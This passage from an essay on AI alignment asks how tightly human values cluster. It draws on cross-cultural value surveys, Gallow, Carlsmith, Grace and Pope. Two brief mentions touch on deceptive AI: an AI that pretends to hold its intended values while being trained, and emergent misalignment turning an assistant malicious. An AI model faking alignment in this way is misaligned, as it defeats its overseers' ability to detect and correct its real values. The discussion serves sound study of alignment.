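Few writers who speak of a random mind specify a probability distribution, but the philosopher Gallow does in *Instrumental Divergence*. He wants to test Bostrom's claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by a function D that assigns a real number to each world, meaning each complete way things could turn out. The set of all such functions is his formal version of Yudkowsky's mind design space.

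Gallow then assumes a probability distribution over these functions that meets three conditions. First, we expect Sia's desires to be satisfied to the same degree, μ, in every world. Second, for any amount x, a world is as likely to score at least μ + x as at most μ − x. Third, how much she likes some worlds is independent of how much she likes the others. He chose these conditions because the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect one desire over another.

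Little follows from them about what Sia will do. In a single decision between two acts, she is exactly as likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, she may be more likely to choose some than others. Suppose that her liking for each world follows the same bell curve, that act A leads to one world for certain, and that act B leads to one of four other worlds with equal probability. The spread of her expected utility for an act is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 for A and

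\[
\sqrt{4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}
\]

for B. Averaging over four worlds evens out the good and the bad, so A is more likely than B to be the best act on a long menu, and also more likely to be the worst. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also finds biases towards keeping her present desires and towards having more choices later, but not towards acquiring resources or surviving. In a single decision between three acts that lead to different worlds, each act has at least a 25% chance of being her choice.

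Gallow's measure treats the values of Sia, an agent whose desires are randomly chosen, as independent across worlds, so we can't infer how much she likes one world from how much she likes another. If she hates a world in which she loses a leg, we learn nothing about her attitude to a world that differs from it only in the position of one grain of sand. Human values aren't like this, and neither are the values of any agent we could easily describe. A paperclip maximiser, for example, gives the same score to all worlds with the same number of paperclips, which has a probability of zero if the scores follow independent bell curves. The human region is therefore negligible under Gallow's measure, but so is the region of paperclip maximisers.

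A critic objected that we should expect agents to value similar worlds similarly. This would also change how far apart random minds are. With 10,000 independent worlds, the typical cosine between two agents' values is 0.01. If the worlds fall into 100 equally large kinds, and agents care only about the kind, the typical cosine is 0.1. Gallow has defended his distribution as the most natural one he could think of, chosen out of charity to the thesis he was testing, and asks critics to propose a better one. That is a fair request for anyone who makes claims about what most minds would want, but it is less of a problem for someone who doubts that "most minds" means anything.

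### Which kinds of smallness survive

The percentages are the least robust measure of smallness because they depend on how each concern is scaled. In the space with 100 axes, humans fill 0.003% of the volume if they range from 0 to 0.9 on every axis. If we replace each value with its tenth root, the same people fill 35%.

If human values vary in fewer directions than the whole space has, the human region has zero volume, just as a perfectly thin sheet of paper does. The volume stays zero under any smooth stretching of the axes. But every other population that varies in fewer directions than the space also has zero volume. The human region can also have nonzero weight under a simplicity prior, which gives some weight to every value system that has a finite description.

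The most durable version of the claim is that the human region has a tiny share of the space under every measure with a short description. This holds if the share is tiny under a simplicity prior, which probably requires that human values be hard to describe briefly, even to a recipient with a great deal of computing power. This version would distinguish humans from agents that value counting sand, but not from aliens with equally complicated values. It also would not settle which values are likely to result from a process that contains a lot of information about humans.

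We can judge whether human values are close together without a measure on all possible minds if we compare humans with some other actual population. Once we specify a distance and a range of situations, we can ask whether two people's values are closer to each other than a person's are to those of a crow or a particular language model. Suppose the gap between people and the models were 50 times the typical gap between two people. Under another distance that was always between one and two times the first, the ratio would still be at least 25. A ratio of 1.5, however, could fall to 0.75, and humans would no longer form a cluster.

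## How much human values differ from one another

Calculating a ratio like that requires an estimate of how much two people's values typically differ. Social scientists have collected data on people's values in most of the world's countries since the 1980s, though usually to answer other questions, such as whether growing wealth makes nations more alike.

### Ten values on a circle

Cross-cultural researchers most often use psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, which distinguishes ten kinds of value: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (care for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for the people one knows), tradition, conformity and security. Respondents rate how important things like wealth, equality and obedience are as guiding principles in their lives. People who care more than average about power tend to care more about achievement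 too, and less about universalism. Schwartz therefore places the ten values around a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones on opposite sides. One axis contrasts openness to change with conservation, and the other contrasts self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) with self-enhancement (power and achievement).

Researchers check the circle by having a computer plot the values on a flat map, placing two values closer together the more strongly people's ratings of them correlate. A statistic called stress measures how badly the map distorts the ratings, with 0 for a perfect fit. *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* (November 2024) reports a stress of 0.056 for samples of 1,523 Swiss and 1,149 British respondents, with the ten values forming the expected circle. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) report in *Cross-Cultural Differences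 and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* that the structure is very similar in more than 80 countries. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) divides the same circle into 19 narrower values and tests them on 6,059 people in ten countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch then tested a revised questionnaire on 53,472 people in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most of them.

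Some researchers have criticized the circular model of values. Strack and Dobewall (*The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*) examined 98 samples from 33 countries and found that the circle is an ellipse in the poorer countries, which suggests that one axis matters more there than the other. Rudnev (*Relations between higher order basic values*) points out that researchers have paid little attention to how strongly the values correlate in different countries, so "the same structure" mostly means that the values are in the same order around the circle.

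Values also fit the circle less closely when researchers measure them without questionnaires. *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* describes a search for the circle in people's writing about their own lives. One axis matched the theory fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but the other reached only 0.35, and power landed close to benevolence, although the two should conflict. Either life stories are a noisy source, or some of the circle's neatness comes from asking people to rate lists of words.

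The circle shows which values compete with each other, but people could agree on that and still prioritize opposing values. How people rank the values is more direct evidence of how much they differ. Hanel and colleagues report that in more than 50 countries people on average rank benevolence, universalism and self-direction highest, and tradition and power lowest.

### Two dimensions of national averages

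The World Values Survey has measured people's views on religion, family, politics and work since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its data to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mainly reflects how much religion matters. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and personal freedom.

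*Exploring the Unknown* (2011) cites Inglehart's 1997 finding that two dimensions accounted for over half of the variance between countries in more than twenty variables. With a set of ten questions, the figure rose above 70%. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed answers to 40 World Values Survey questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries, and found that two components explained 80.7% of the variation between countries. The first component closely matched self-expression values, but the second was only weakly related to secular values. Analyses therefore usually find about two main axes, but not exactly the same ones.

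The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) goes too far in claiming that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions, because the analyses compare national averages. Suppose that people differ greatly in how much they care about adventure, but for reasons unrelated to their nationality. Averaging over 1,000 respondents reduces the variance from such differences to a thousandth of its original size. Adventure would then barely affect the map, although it might be one of the main ways in which any two neighbours differ.

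Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries have grown further apart. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated how widely the national averages spread. Between the first and last waves, the spread grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in children. The share of Australians who named obedience as important fell from 39% in their first survey to 18% in their latest, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. Most of the divergence happened early, after which it slowed. Averaged over all 40 questions, it was modest, at about 0.004 points per wave.

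### Differences within countries

Most of the variation in values is between people in the same country. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) used three data sets: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people from representative samples in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people from the World Values Survey in 62 countries. It found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and only conformity seemed a good candidate for a value that people learn from their national culture. A person's country explains on average 2–12% of the differences between individuals, according to Hanel and colleagues' summary of the results.

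We can turn this share into a comparison of distances. Let the total variance of a value be 1, and let b be the part that lies between countries. The squared difference between two compatriots is then 2(1 − b) on average, and between two people from different countries it is about 2. The typical gap between foreigners is therefore larger by a factor of

\[
\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-b}} .
\]

This is 1.01 for b = 0.02 and 1.07 for b = 0.12. The gap between your values and those of a random person from a random foreign country is therefore typically 1% to 7% larger than the gap between your values and your neighbour's.

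Other data sets give similar results. *Differences in work values* (2014) estimates that about 85% of the variation in what people want from work lies within countries. *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* compares 144,857 workers from 31 language groups, and uses personality as a benchmark because few researchers think culture determines it. Language did not explain much more of the variation in values than in personality. Falk (2016) presents a survey that measured patience, altruism, trust, and willingness to take risks or return favours among 80,000 people in 76 countries. These traits also varied more within countries than between them.

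| Source | Grouping | What varies | Share explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Schwartz | Country | Basic values | 2–12% |
| *Differences in work values* | Country | Work values | about 15% |
| *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* | Language | Basic values | 7–17% |
| *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* | Language | Personality | 3–12% |

Measurement error makes the shares in the last column too low. If a respondent misreads a question or ticks the wrong box, the mistake adds to the differences between individuals but mostly cancels out in the national average. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review from January 2026, cites a study in 17 countries in which the questions on openness to change had an internal consistency of 0.77, so roughly 23% of the variance in scores was noise. Removing that noise would raise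 the share explained by country from 12% to 12/0.77, or about 16%, still much less than the share explained by everything else combined.

Greenfield (2013), a psychologist, objects that Fischer and Schwartz might have found something different decades earlier. Cities, schools and the internet have spread to nearly every country, which in her view makes countries more alike and the people within them more varied. Jackson and Medvedev's data count against her account for the years since 1981, because countries' values moved apart and the variation within countries showed no general trend. But she may still be right about the longer transition from villages to cities, most of which happened before anyone ran such surveys in most countries.

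People who agree on abstract values can also disagree about what those values require. Hanel and colleagues cite research showing that people in Turkey value equality as much as other Europeans do but support equality between men and women less. In Turkey, the two attitudes are slightly negatively related. Hanel and colleagues also asked 630 people in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which a given value matters, and found several meaningful differences between the countries in the behaviour people described. Another 677 participants could usually identify the value that an example from another country was meant to illustrate. People therefore seem to understand the values in much the same way but associate them with different conduct. Two people who look very close on a measure of ten abstract values may be further apart on one that also includes the outcomes they would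 vote for.

### What questionnaires leave out

All of these studies measure how people differ, so they cannot detect a value that everyone holds to the same degree. Factor analysis and the effective dimension both depend only on variation, so a question that every respondent answers the same way adds no dimension.

If 1,000 people rated from 0 to 10 how much they would like a universe containing as many paperclips as possible, and all answered 0, the variance would be 0. If one paperclip maximiser joined the sample and answered 10, the variance would rise to about 0.1, and an analyst would probably discard the question as uninformative. If half the respondents were paperclip maximisers, the variance would be 25, and paperclips could easily be the first dimension of a map of the respondents' values. The humans' answers would be the same in all three surveys.

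Survey designers have limited time with each respondent, so they prefer questions on which people disagree, such as divorce or the importance of God. They rarely ask about things nearly everyone agrees on, such as whether it would be bad if all children died in agony. This choice of questions makes human values look more different than they would if people judged a random list of possible events. Jackson and Medvedev acknowledge that their 40 questions are not exhaustive and that other questions might give different results.

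Some standard ways of analyzing survey answers also remove evidence of shared values. The values researcher Julie Anne Lee notes that people tend to rate most of the values on a list as important, so their answers cluster at one end of the scale. Researchers often respond by comparing only how people rank the values. This method is sensible for studying differences between cultures. But if everyone on Earth thought kindness mattered a great deal and differed only in how they ranked it against self-reliance, the rankings would show only the disagreement.

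Surveys can show the shape of the human region, such as which directions it extends in and whether nations occupy separate parts of it, but not how large it is compared with the rest of the value space, because all their respondents are human. Aliens with nothing in common with us could answer a questionnaire about their own disputes, and their answers could also vary along two clear dimensions.

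### The case for a tight cluster

Tooby and Cosmides argued that people share their complex psychological machinery and differ mostly in degree. The survey results fit this view fairly well, since people in dozens of countries recognise the same ten kinds of value but give them different weights. The circle formed by these values, with benevolence opposite power, is only weak evidence for shared machinery. Any creature that lives among others and has limited time must choose between helping them and getting ahead of them, so a similar opposition might appear in a very different social species. Attitudes to homosexuality also diverged within about forty years, far too fast for genetic change, so shared machinery evidently leaves room for large disagreements about how to live.

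The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that many of those disagreements are less fundamental than they look. His blog essay *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) starts with disagreements that may really be about facts. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 might have shared his values but believed that their religion was literally true and that a spectacular attack would free people from oppression. He does not claim to know this, but he suspects that even a hijacker who said American lives were worthless would push an American child out of the way of a falling anvil.

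Alexander then argues that differences in value are usually matters of degree. Some Americans say their government should treat foreigners exactly like citizens, but he has never heard them seriously propose moving most of the Medicaid budget, which pays for poor Americans' health care, to clinics in Africa. Some who say a country should look after only its own people supported sending help to Japan after the 2011 tsunami. Both sides seem to have some concern for strangers and some preference for people close to them, but each turns one of these into a principle and disregards the other. These principles also change with politics. He says that half of the liberals who find opposition to immigration incomprehensible were against immigration themselves ten years earlier.

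His anvil example is a guess, and differences of degree can be large. But he identifies a real problem with the surveys, which record the principles people state. If those principles follow political convenience, a wide gap between two countries' answers may reflect a much smaller gap in what people prefer for its own sake.

Alexander accepts that some differences are fundamental. He and a former girlfriend agreed on nearly every political and social question, but she thought it morally good to create additional happy people and he did not. After about a dozen debates they were no closer to agreement. He also says he would accept the extinction of half of all species in exchange for something useful if those species were obscure snails and sponges, and this horrifies some of his fellow environmentalists. These differences almost never affect what he and his friends do or vote for.

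Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, think much of what people share is older than humanity. They propose that human values consist, informally, of mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. Their account of mammalian values relies on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who identify seven emotional systems in the older, deeper parts of the mammalian brain: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Young mammals show the panic response when they lose contact with their mothers, and the care system leads adults to look after them. Sarma and Hay suggest that an AI could start with a model of these systems and learn the rest of human values by observing people, which might take fewer examples than starting from nothing.

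They also suggest that many conflicts between people are over positions rather than values. For example, if one friend wants Indian food because they want something spicy, and another wants Italian because they want noodles, a Thai restaurant will satisfy both. A more intelligent mind might find similar solutions to disputes between cultures.

If they are right, humans form a cluster partly because all mammals do. That would support Bostrom's view that humans are close together compared with all possible minds, but it would also place cows and rats close to us. The seven emotional systems also don't fully determine what an animal or person values. A mother cat and a human aid worker may both rely on the care system, yet the cat cares only about her kittens. The systems could be the same in every person while what people come to care about differs widely.

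### How small differences could grow

Shared drives can even put people in direct conflict. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of two egoists, Bob and Sally, who each want good things for themselves. They have identical drives but prefer nearly opposite outcomes, since Bob wants Bob to have the money and Sally wants Sally to have it. Whether they are close together in value space depends on whether its axes represent drives or outcomes.

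Carlsmith's main argument concerns people who make their values fully consistent and then pursue them with enormous power. It uses extremal Goodhart, an idea named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Two utility functions that mostly agree about the options available in daily life may disagree about the vastly larger set available to a very powerful agent. The option that scores highest on one function may then score no better than a random option on the other.

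AI safety writers argue that an AI with slightly wrong values could be disastrous. Carlsmith observes that the same argument would apply to any two people whose values differ at all, unless something special about humans prevents it. His example is classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians, who only want to minimise suffering. The two groups often read the same blogs and think in similar ways.

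Suppose Ruth, a classical utilitarian, and Karl, a negative utilitarian, both sit on the board of a charity. The first four rows below are options the charity has today, and the last two would require almost unlimited power. The scores are invented, and each one is the change in what Ruth or Karl cares about.

| Option | Change in happiness | Change in suffering | Ruth's score | Karl's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
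| Fund a malaria clinic | +20 | −100 | 120 | 100 |
| Fund a food bank | +10 | −40 | 50 | 40 |
| Plant a park | +15 | −5 | 20 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fill the galaxies with happy minds | +1 trillion | +1 billion | 999 billion | −1 billion |
| End all life painlessly | −3 million | −2 million | −1 million | 2 million |

Ruth and Karl rank the charity's options in the same order, and their scores have a correlation of 0.99, so they could work together for decades without a serious argument. When we add the last two rows, the correlation falls to almost exactly −1. Each person's best option is now the other's worst, although neither has changed their mind.

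AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, gives a similar example on its page *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*. A utilitarian and a Christian might both work to reduce poverty today. With far more control over the world, the utilitarian might replace humans with systems that produce pleasure efficiently, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would see the other's future as a terrible loss. The page concludes that AI could be catastrophic simply by giving some people enough power to get what they want.

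These examples depend on people wanting ever more of something. Suppose Ruth stops caring about extra happiness once the total reaches 10 million. The total is now 3 million, so filling the galaxies would add only 7 million in value for her, against a billion in added suffering. She would reject the plan as firmly as Karl does, though they would still disagree about ending all life. Carlsmith considers whether values might level off like this and asks why, if that solves the problem between humans, an AI's values couldn't level off too.

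Another reply is that people would come to agree if they thought long enough. AI Impacts mentions this possibility, but Carlsmith calls it a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He says human minds are a tangle of loosely connected parts, and how people resolve their inner conflicts may depend on small details of where they start. Alexander's debates with his girlfriend are evidence against convergence because the two started with nearly everything in common, but the evidence is weak because a dozen discussions fall far short of extensive reflection.

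It is also unclear whose values diverge in these cases. Hardly anyone resembles Ruth or Karl, and if Alexander is right that people have an unprincipled mixture of concerns, making those concerns consistent would replace their values with new ones. Two people's current values could therefore be similar even if the consistent versions were very different. Carlsmith doubts that this is a good way to judge people, and he thinks a great many humans would create a future much better than one full of paperclips.

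The survey results and Carlsmith's argument are therefore compatible, because the distance between two value systems depends on the range of situations considered. Surveys cover situations that respondents can recognise, where most people's values seem fairly close. Nobody has measured how far apart people's values would be if they had the power to rearrange galaxies.

### Human differences as a yardstick

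Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that human values occupy a region rather than a single point, since people would probably still disagree somewhat after any amount of reflection. Even one person might arrive at different values depending on how their reflection went. If an AI's values fell within the human region, Grace argues, a future under its control would be no worse in expectation than one controlled by other humans. Failing to match human values exactly would therefore not necessarily lead to disaster. To assess the danger, we need to know how far the AI's values are from the human values it was trained on, and how large a distance is safe.

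Grace thinks d could be small. People also learn many of their values from examples, so the errors that make them differ from one another may be about as large as an AI's errors, which more training data should reduce. Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could ruin the future, perhaps by making it one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet programs that learn to draw faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory does make that mistake, much as a philosopher writing down human values from memory might forget boredom.

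An AI's distance from average human values is a poor guide to safety on its own, because it also matters which values differ. Suppose that scores for how much people care about tradition have a standard deviation of 10 points, while scores for wanting to spare children from agony have a standard deviation of only 0.1, because nearly everyone cares about it equally. An AI 5 points from the average on tradition would be well within the normal human range. An AI the same 5 points below average on sparing children would be 50 standard deviations away, far outside the human range. A survey would also be much more likely to catch the harmless difference, since it would probably ask about tradition and not about the agony of children.

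Grace's comparison with faces reduces this worry somewhat, because training examples should include the values that everyone shares, just as photographs of faces include noses. But no example of human conduct shows someone with the power to fill the galaxies, whereas photographs cover nearly all the angles from which we want to see a face. People have no experience of such power either, but they may extend their values to that situation in similar ways because they have similar brains, and an AI might do so differently. Grace makes an exception for an AI that understands it is being trained and pretends to have the intended values, since its real values could be almost anything.

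Ordinary differences in human values also look safer than they are because people live under constraints. Grace describes a larger region around human values, containing the values of anyone society can keep in line through incentives. For example, particularly evil people mostly avoid doing terrible things because it isn't in their interest. She says this region is probably smaller for more capable creatures. A difference in values that causes no trouble between two citizens might be dangerous between a citizen and a dictator, so a difference that is safe between humans may not be safe between a human and a superintelligent AI.

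It is hard to believe both that human values form a tight cluster and that any small error in an AI's values would be catastrophic. If small differences in values become catastrophic under extreme power, then differences between humans should too, and the cluster would be tight only in ordinary circumstances. If differences between humans would remain tolerable even then, so should errors in an AI's values that are similar in size and direction.

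## Whether shared ways of learning make the space smaller

Grace's suggestion that an AI's errors may be about as large as the differences between people assumes that AIs and people acquire values in similar ways. Quintin Pope argued for something like this assumption in 2023, after Yudkowsky said on a podcast that all humans sit in a tiny corner of a giant sphere of minds. Pope's reply is about the reachable set, the value systems that a given process, such as neural network training, can produce. If that set is small and overlaps the human region, the size of the whole space matters little.

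### Pope's argument

Almost every random grid of coloured pixels looks like static, so photographs fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. Pope compares sets of real data like this one to a sparse ball of hair, with thin, twisted strands separated by large empty spaces. He expects the powerful minds that people could soon build to form a similar set.

He then claims that very few learning processes can produce a powerful mind. Researchers have tried evolving better network designs, letting networks edit themselves and training networks to train other networks, but he says most of these methods don't work very well. He says the method that does work resembles the brain's, because in both cases the system learns mainly by predicting what it will observe, and a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning directs the result. The developers of language models mostly weren't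 trying to copy the brain, so Pope thinks evolution and engineers found the same solution independently.

Pope thinks a mind can vary little once its learning process and data are fixed, and he cites two experiments as evidence. His last premise is that the data come mostly from people, in particular from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. He concludes that future AIs will occupy a compact region and will be more like humans than their learning processes alone would make them. He even expects humans to be spread widely within that region, because people's lives differ greatly while AI developers use much the same text.

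The step from photographs to minds is the weakest in the argument. We can check that photographs fill a thin set by looking at many of them, but we have no sample of powerful minds from many different origins. A thin set can also extend far, so one that passes through the region of human values could end well outside it. In emergent misalignment, for example, a change along one or a few directions inside a language model can turn a helpful assistant into a malicious one.

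AI systems also came to resemble brains less independently than Pope suggests. Neural networks began as simplified models of neurons, and reinforcement learning took many of its ideas from research on how animals learn. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that no other approach would work. But many alternatives have failed, which is some evidence that few processes can compete with today's methods.

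### Training with forty dials

One of the two experiments Pope cites comes from Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Train Deep Neural Networks in 40-D Subspaces*. A network's weights are the connection strengths that training adjusts. We can treat a network with 28.5 million weights as a point in a space of 28.5 million dimensions, and training moves this point along a path. Li and colleagues suspected that the path stays close to a flat subspace with very few dimensions. They tested this in three steps:

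1. They trained a network normally, adjusting all its weights, and saved a copy of the weights after each pass through the training images.
2. They calculated the 40 directions that accounted for most of the variation among the saved copies.
3. They went back to the original starting weights and trained again, moving only along those 40 directions.

The network with 28.5 million weights learned to sort small pictures into 100 categories. It reached 68.9% accuracy after 200 passes of normal training. When trained only along 40 directions, it reached 68.7% if the directions came from the first 50 passes of a normal run, and 70.2% if they came from the first 100. Ten other kinds of network gave similar results.

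Pope describes the result as an ImageNet classifier with 40 trained parameters out of nearly 30 million, but this combines two experiments from the 2021 paper. For ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of pictures, Li and colleagues used a different network and 120 directions. They reached 69.7% accuracy, against 69.8% for normal training. The higher number doesn't weaken Pope's case, since 120 is still tiny compared with millions.

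How they chose the directions matters more. Fifty saved copies are points that span at most 49 dimensions, just as two points always lie on a line, so a 40-dimensional subspace would unsurprisingly cover most of the variation among them. It is surprising that the subspace also contains a much better network than the one the normal run had reached after 50 passes, which had an accuracy of only 58.4%.

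Each direction is also a list of 28.5 million numbers, so the 40 directions together contain 1.14 billion. Forty directions are enough only because an earlier run, in which every weight could change, determined what they should be. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension* (2018) describes a test that doesn't need an earlier run. Experimenters train networks in randomly oriented subspaces of increasing size until solutions first appear.

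Pope infers that the 40-direction method would produce a set of possible minds with an intrinsic dimension of 40 or less. That is true of the minds reachable from one starting point along one set of directions. But training from different random weights would follow a different path and give a different set of directions, so the low dimension within each run doesn't show that separate runs produce similar networks. To learn how much trained networks differ, we have to compare networks from separate runs.

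Claims about tiny subspaces also need care because the directions containing most of the weights' movement may contribute little to learning. At each moment of training, the direction in which the weights should move lies mostly within the few directions in which the network's error curves most sharply. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, restricted training to these directions and found that the error stopped falling. They tested different directions from those of Li and colleagues, so the two results are compatible.

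A network's activity can also be low-dimensional because its tasks are easy. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, from 2026, examines networks that learned a standard set of simple cognitive tasks. Their activity occupied only about two or three dimensions, apparently because the main thing they had to remember was the angle of the response. The best network models of the brain's visual cortex seem to benefit from more dimensions, according to *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*. A mind that could run a company would presumably need more still. However, these figures describe activity inside one network rather than differences between networks, so even complicated networks could be nearly identical to one another.

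### Networks that can exchange parts

Pope's other experiment does compare separate networks. Two networks that learn from the same pictures usually assign them different internal coordinates, because the networks start with different random weights. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* that the angles between items are nearly the same in both networks. They therefore describe each item by its similarity to a fixed list of reference items, called anchors.

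Suppose the anchors are "cat" and "car", and one network places "kitten" 10 degrees from "cat" and 80 degrees from "car". Its relative coordinates are the cosines of those angles, 0.98 and 0.17. If another network has the same arrangement rotated by a quarter turn, the original coordinates are different but the relative ones are identical.

Moschella and colleagues tried this on two systems that had learned from different collections of text to represent English words as lists of numbers. With the original coordinates, the average cosine similarity between the two systems' lists for the same word was 0.01. With 300 anchors it was 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other system was usually the same word.

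They then joined the first part of one network, which encodes the input, to the last part of another, which produces the answer. With relative coordinates, a program that had learned to tell good product reviews from bad ones in English could also judge Spanish reviews through a Spanish encoder. It scored 90 out of 100 on English reviews, 83 on Spanish ones and 66 on Japanese ones. Without relative coordinates, the Spanish and Japanese scores were 44 and 49.

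Joining different kinds of image network worked less well. On ImageNet, joined networks scored between 31 and 62, while networks with their own parts scored between 73 and 82. The joined networks still scored far above chance for 1,000 categories, so the networks must organise pictures in similar ways to some extent, but the large losses show that the similarity is only partial.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a more general version of this idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that better language models matched vision models more closely in which items they represented as similar. But the match reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference. Moschella and colleagues had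 already noted that researchers still debated whether good networks learn similar representations, and that the idea lacked a strong theoretical justification.

Some researchers also claim that the weights of different networks converge. According to a summary by lukeplato in *Deep Neural Networks Converge to Universal Low-Dimensional Subspaces Across Diverse Tasks*, a study of over 1,100 models found that a few shared directions capture most of the variation in their weights. Many of these models were sets of small adjustments to a single trained language model, Mistral-7B. Adjustments to the same model are likely to be alike, so their similarity is weaker evidence that separately trained networks converge.

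If networks resemble each other only because they learned from the same web pages, that still supports Pope's view that data shape a mind more than the details of the learning process do. His view doesn't require networks to converge on reality itself.

### From shared concepts to shared preferences

Even perfect agreement between two systems' representations wouldn't show that they have the same values. If we reverse the sign of the final output of the program that judges reviews, it will pick out the worst products instead of the best, although its encoder hasn't changed. Likewise, a con artist needs an accurate idea of what the victim wants, but doesn't have to want the victim to get it.

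The experiments depend on this separation between concepts and their use. Moschella and colleagues could attach a new final part to an existing encoder because the encoder doesn't determine how the final part uses the information it receives. The fact that parts can be swapped between networks is therefore evidence that AIs will have concepts like ours, but little direct evidence that they will have preferences like ours.

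Shared concepts still remove one obstacle to shared values. Pope points out that our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them care about it directly. It could only give them rewards for things like sweet food. An AI that learns from human text will presumably have a concept of kindness, so training can make the AI care about kindness directly. Whether it does depends on what the training rewards and demonstrates.

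Yudkowsky discussed the task of making an AI duplicate a strawberry down to its cells without destroying the world. Pope replies that nobody could raise a child to care only about duplicating strawberries, and that the training data to give an AI that goal don't exist either. There are many examples of people acting on human values, so he expects those values to be far easier to instil. If he is right, how easy it is to produce a value system depends on how often that system appears in the data, and we can't work this out by counting possible goals.

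But developers don't always need examples from people. AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any human without studying human games, because a computer can score any number of games automatically. Pope mentions this case and replies that open-ended work such as scientific research has no simple score. His reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Pope's argument from the human origin of training data applies less to systems that learn more in this way.

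### Where human values get their rewards

Pope's account of human values comes from shard theory, which he developed with the alignment researcher Alex Turner. According to the theory, a reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it. Over time this produces many influences on decisions, called shards, each active in particular situations. One shard might make a person seek out food when they pass a bakery, and another might make them comfort a crying friend. On this account, a value system is a collection of shards and need not contain one overall goal.

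Liking ice cream shows how this works. Ancestors who ate sweet, salty and fatty food had more children, so evolution gave humans brain circuits that reward eating it. Genes don't specify a liking for ice cream itself, but these circuits respond to the sugar and fat in ice cream, so someone who tries it receives a strong reward and becomes more inclined to look for it.

Yudkowsky uses the same example to argue that we can't predict what a training process will make a mind want, since evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who love ice cream. Pope objects that this confuses two levels. Evolution shapes genes, which set up a brain's learning process, whereas AI training changes the weights that store what the system has learned. He adds that an ancient hunter and a modern child are separate learners who grew up with different rewards, and that the child alone wants ice cream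 because the hunter never ate any. Pope concludes that to keep an AI from acquiring a bad preference, we should avoid rewarding the bad action. He concedes that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact form they don't know.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes also thinks that most of the human brain learns from scratch, but he thinks a machine that learned the same way with different rewards could understand us very well and not care about us. He distinguishes the learning part of the brain, which includes the cortex, from a steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies innate drives and rewards. In his view, the steering part contains specific machinery for social feelings such as compassion and the desire for approval. Evolution built this machinery, and AI developers don't know how to reproduce it.

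Psychopathy gives his view some support. A psychopath may have ordinary intelligence, grow up in the same town and read the same books as other people, yet feel little for them. Dogs are another example. A dog and its owner probably learn from rewards in much the same way, but they come to value different things because their rewards, bodies and experiences differ.

Shard theorists can answer that developers don't have to copy the hypothalamus, because an AI's values depend on which behaviour its training reinforces, and people can choose that directly. This is a reasonable answer if the rewarded behaviour covers enough situations. But a parent can rely on a child's innate compassion in situations no one has taught the child about. An AI without that drive needs something else in its training to guide it in such situations.

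In either case, a shared learning process doesn't make the reachable set small until we also specify the rewards and data. A process that produces kind people when it starts with human drives might produce something very different when it starts with a reward for high scores. Pope's argument for an overlap with humans therefore depends mostly on his premise about data.

### Learning by imitation

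*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) gives a different reason to think that AIs will have minds like ours. Jacob Cannell argues that training on internet text is a way of distilling human minds. Distillation reproduces a network by training a second one to match many of its inputs and outputs, without needing to see its weights. On his account, human text is a partial record of what brains produce, so a language model that learns to predict it becomes a partial copy of human minds.

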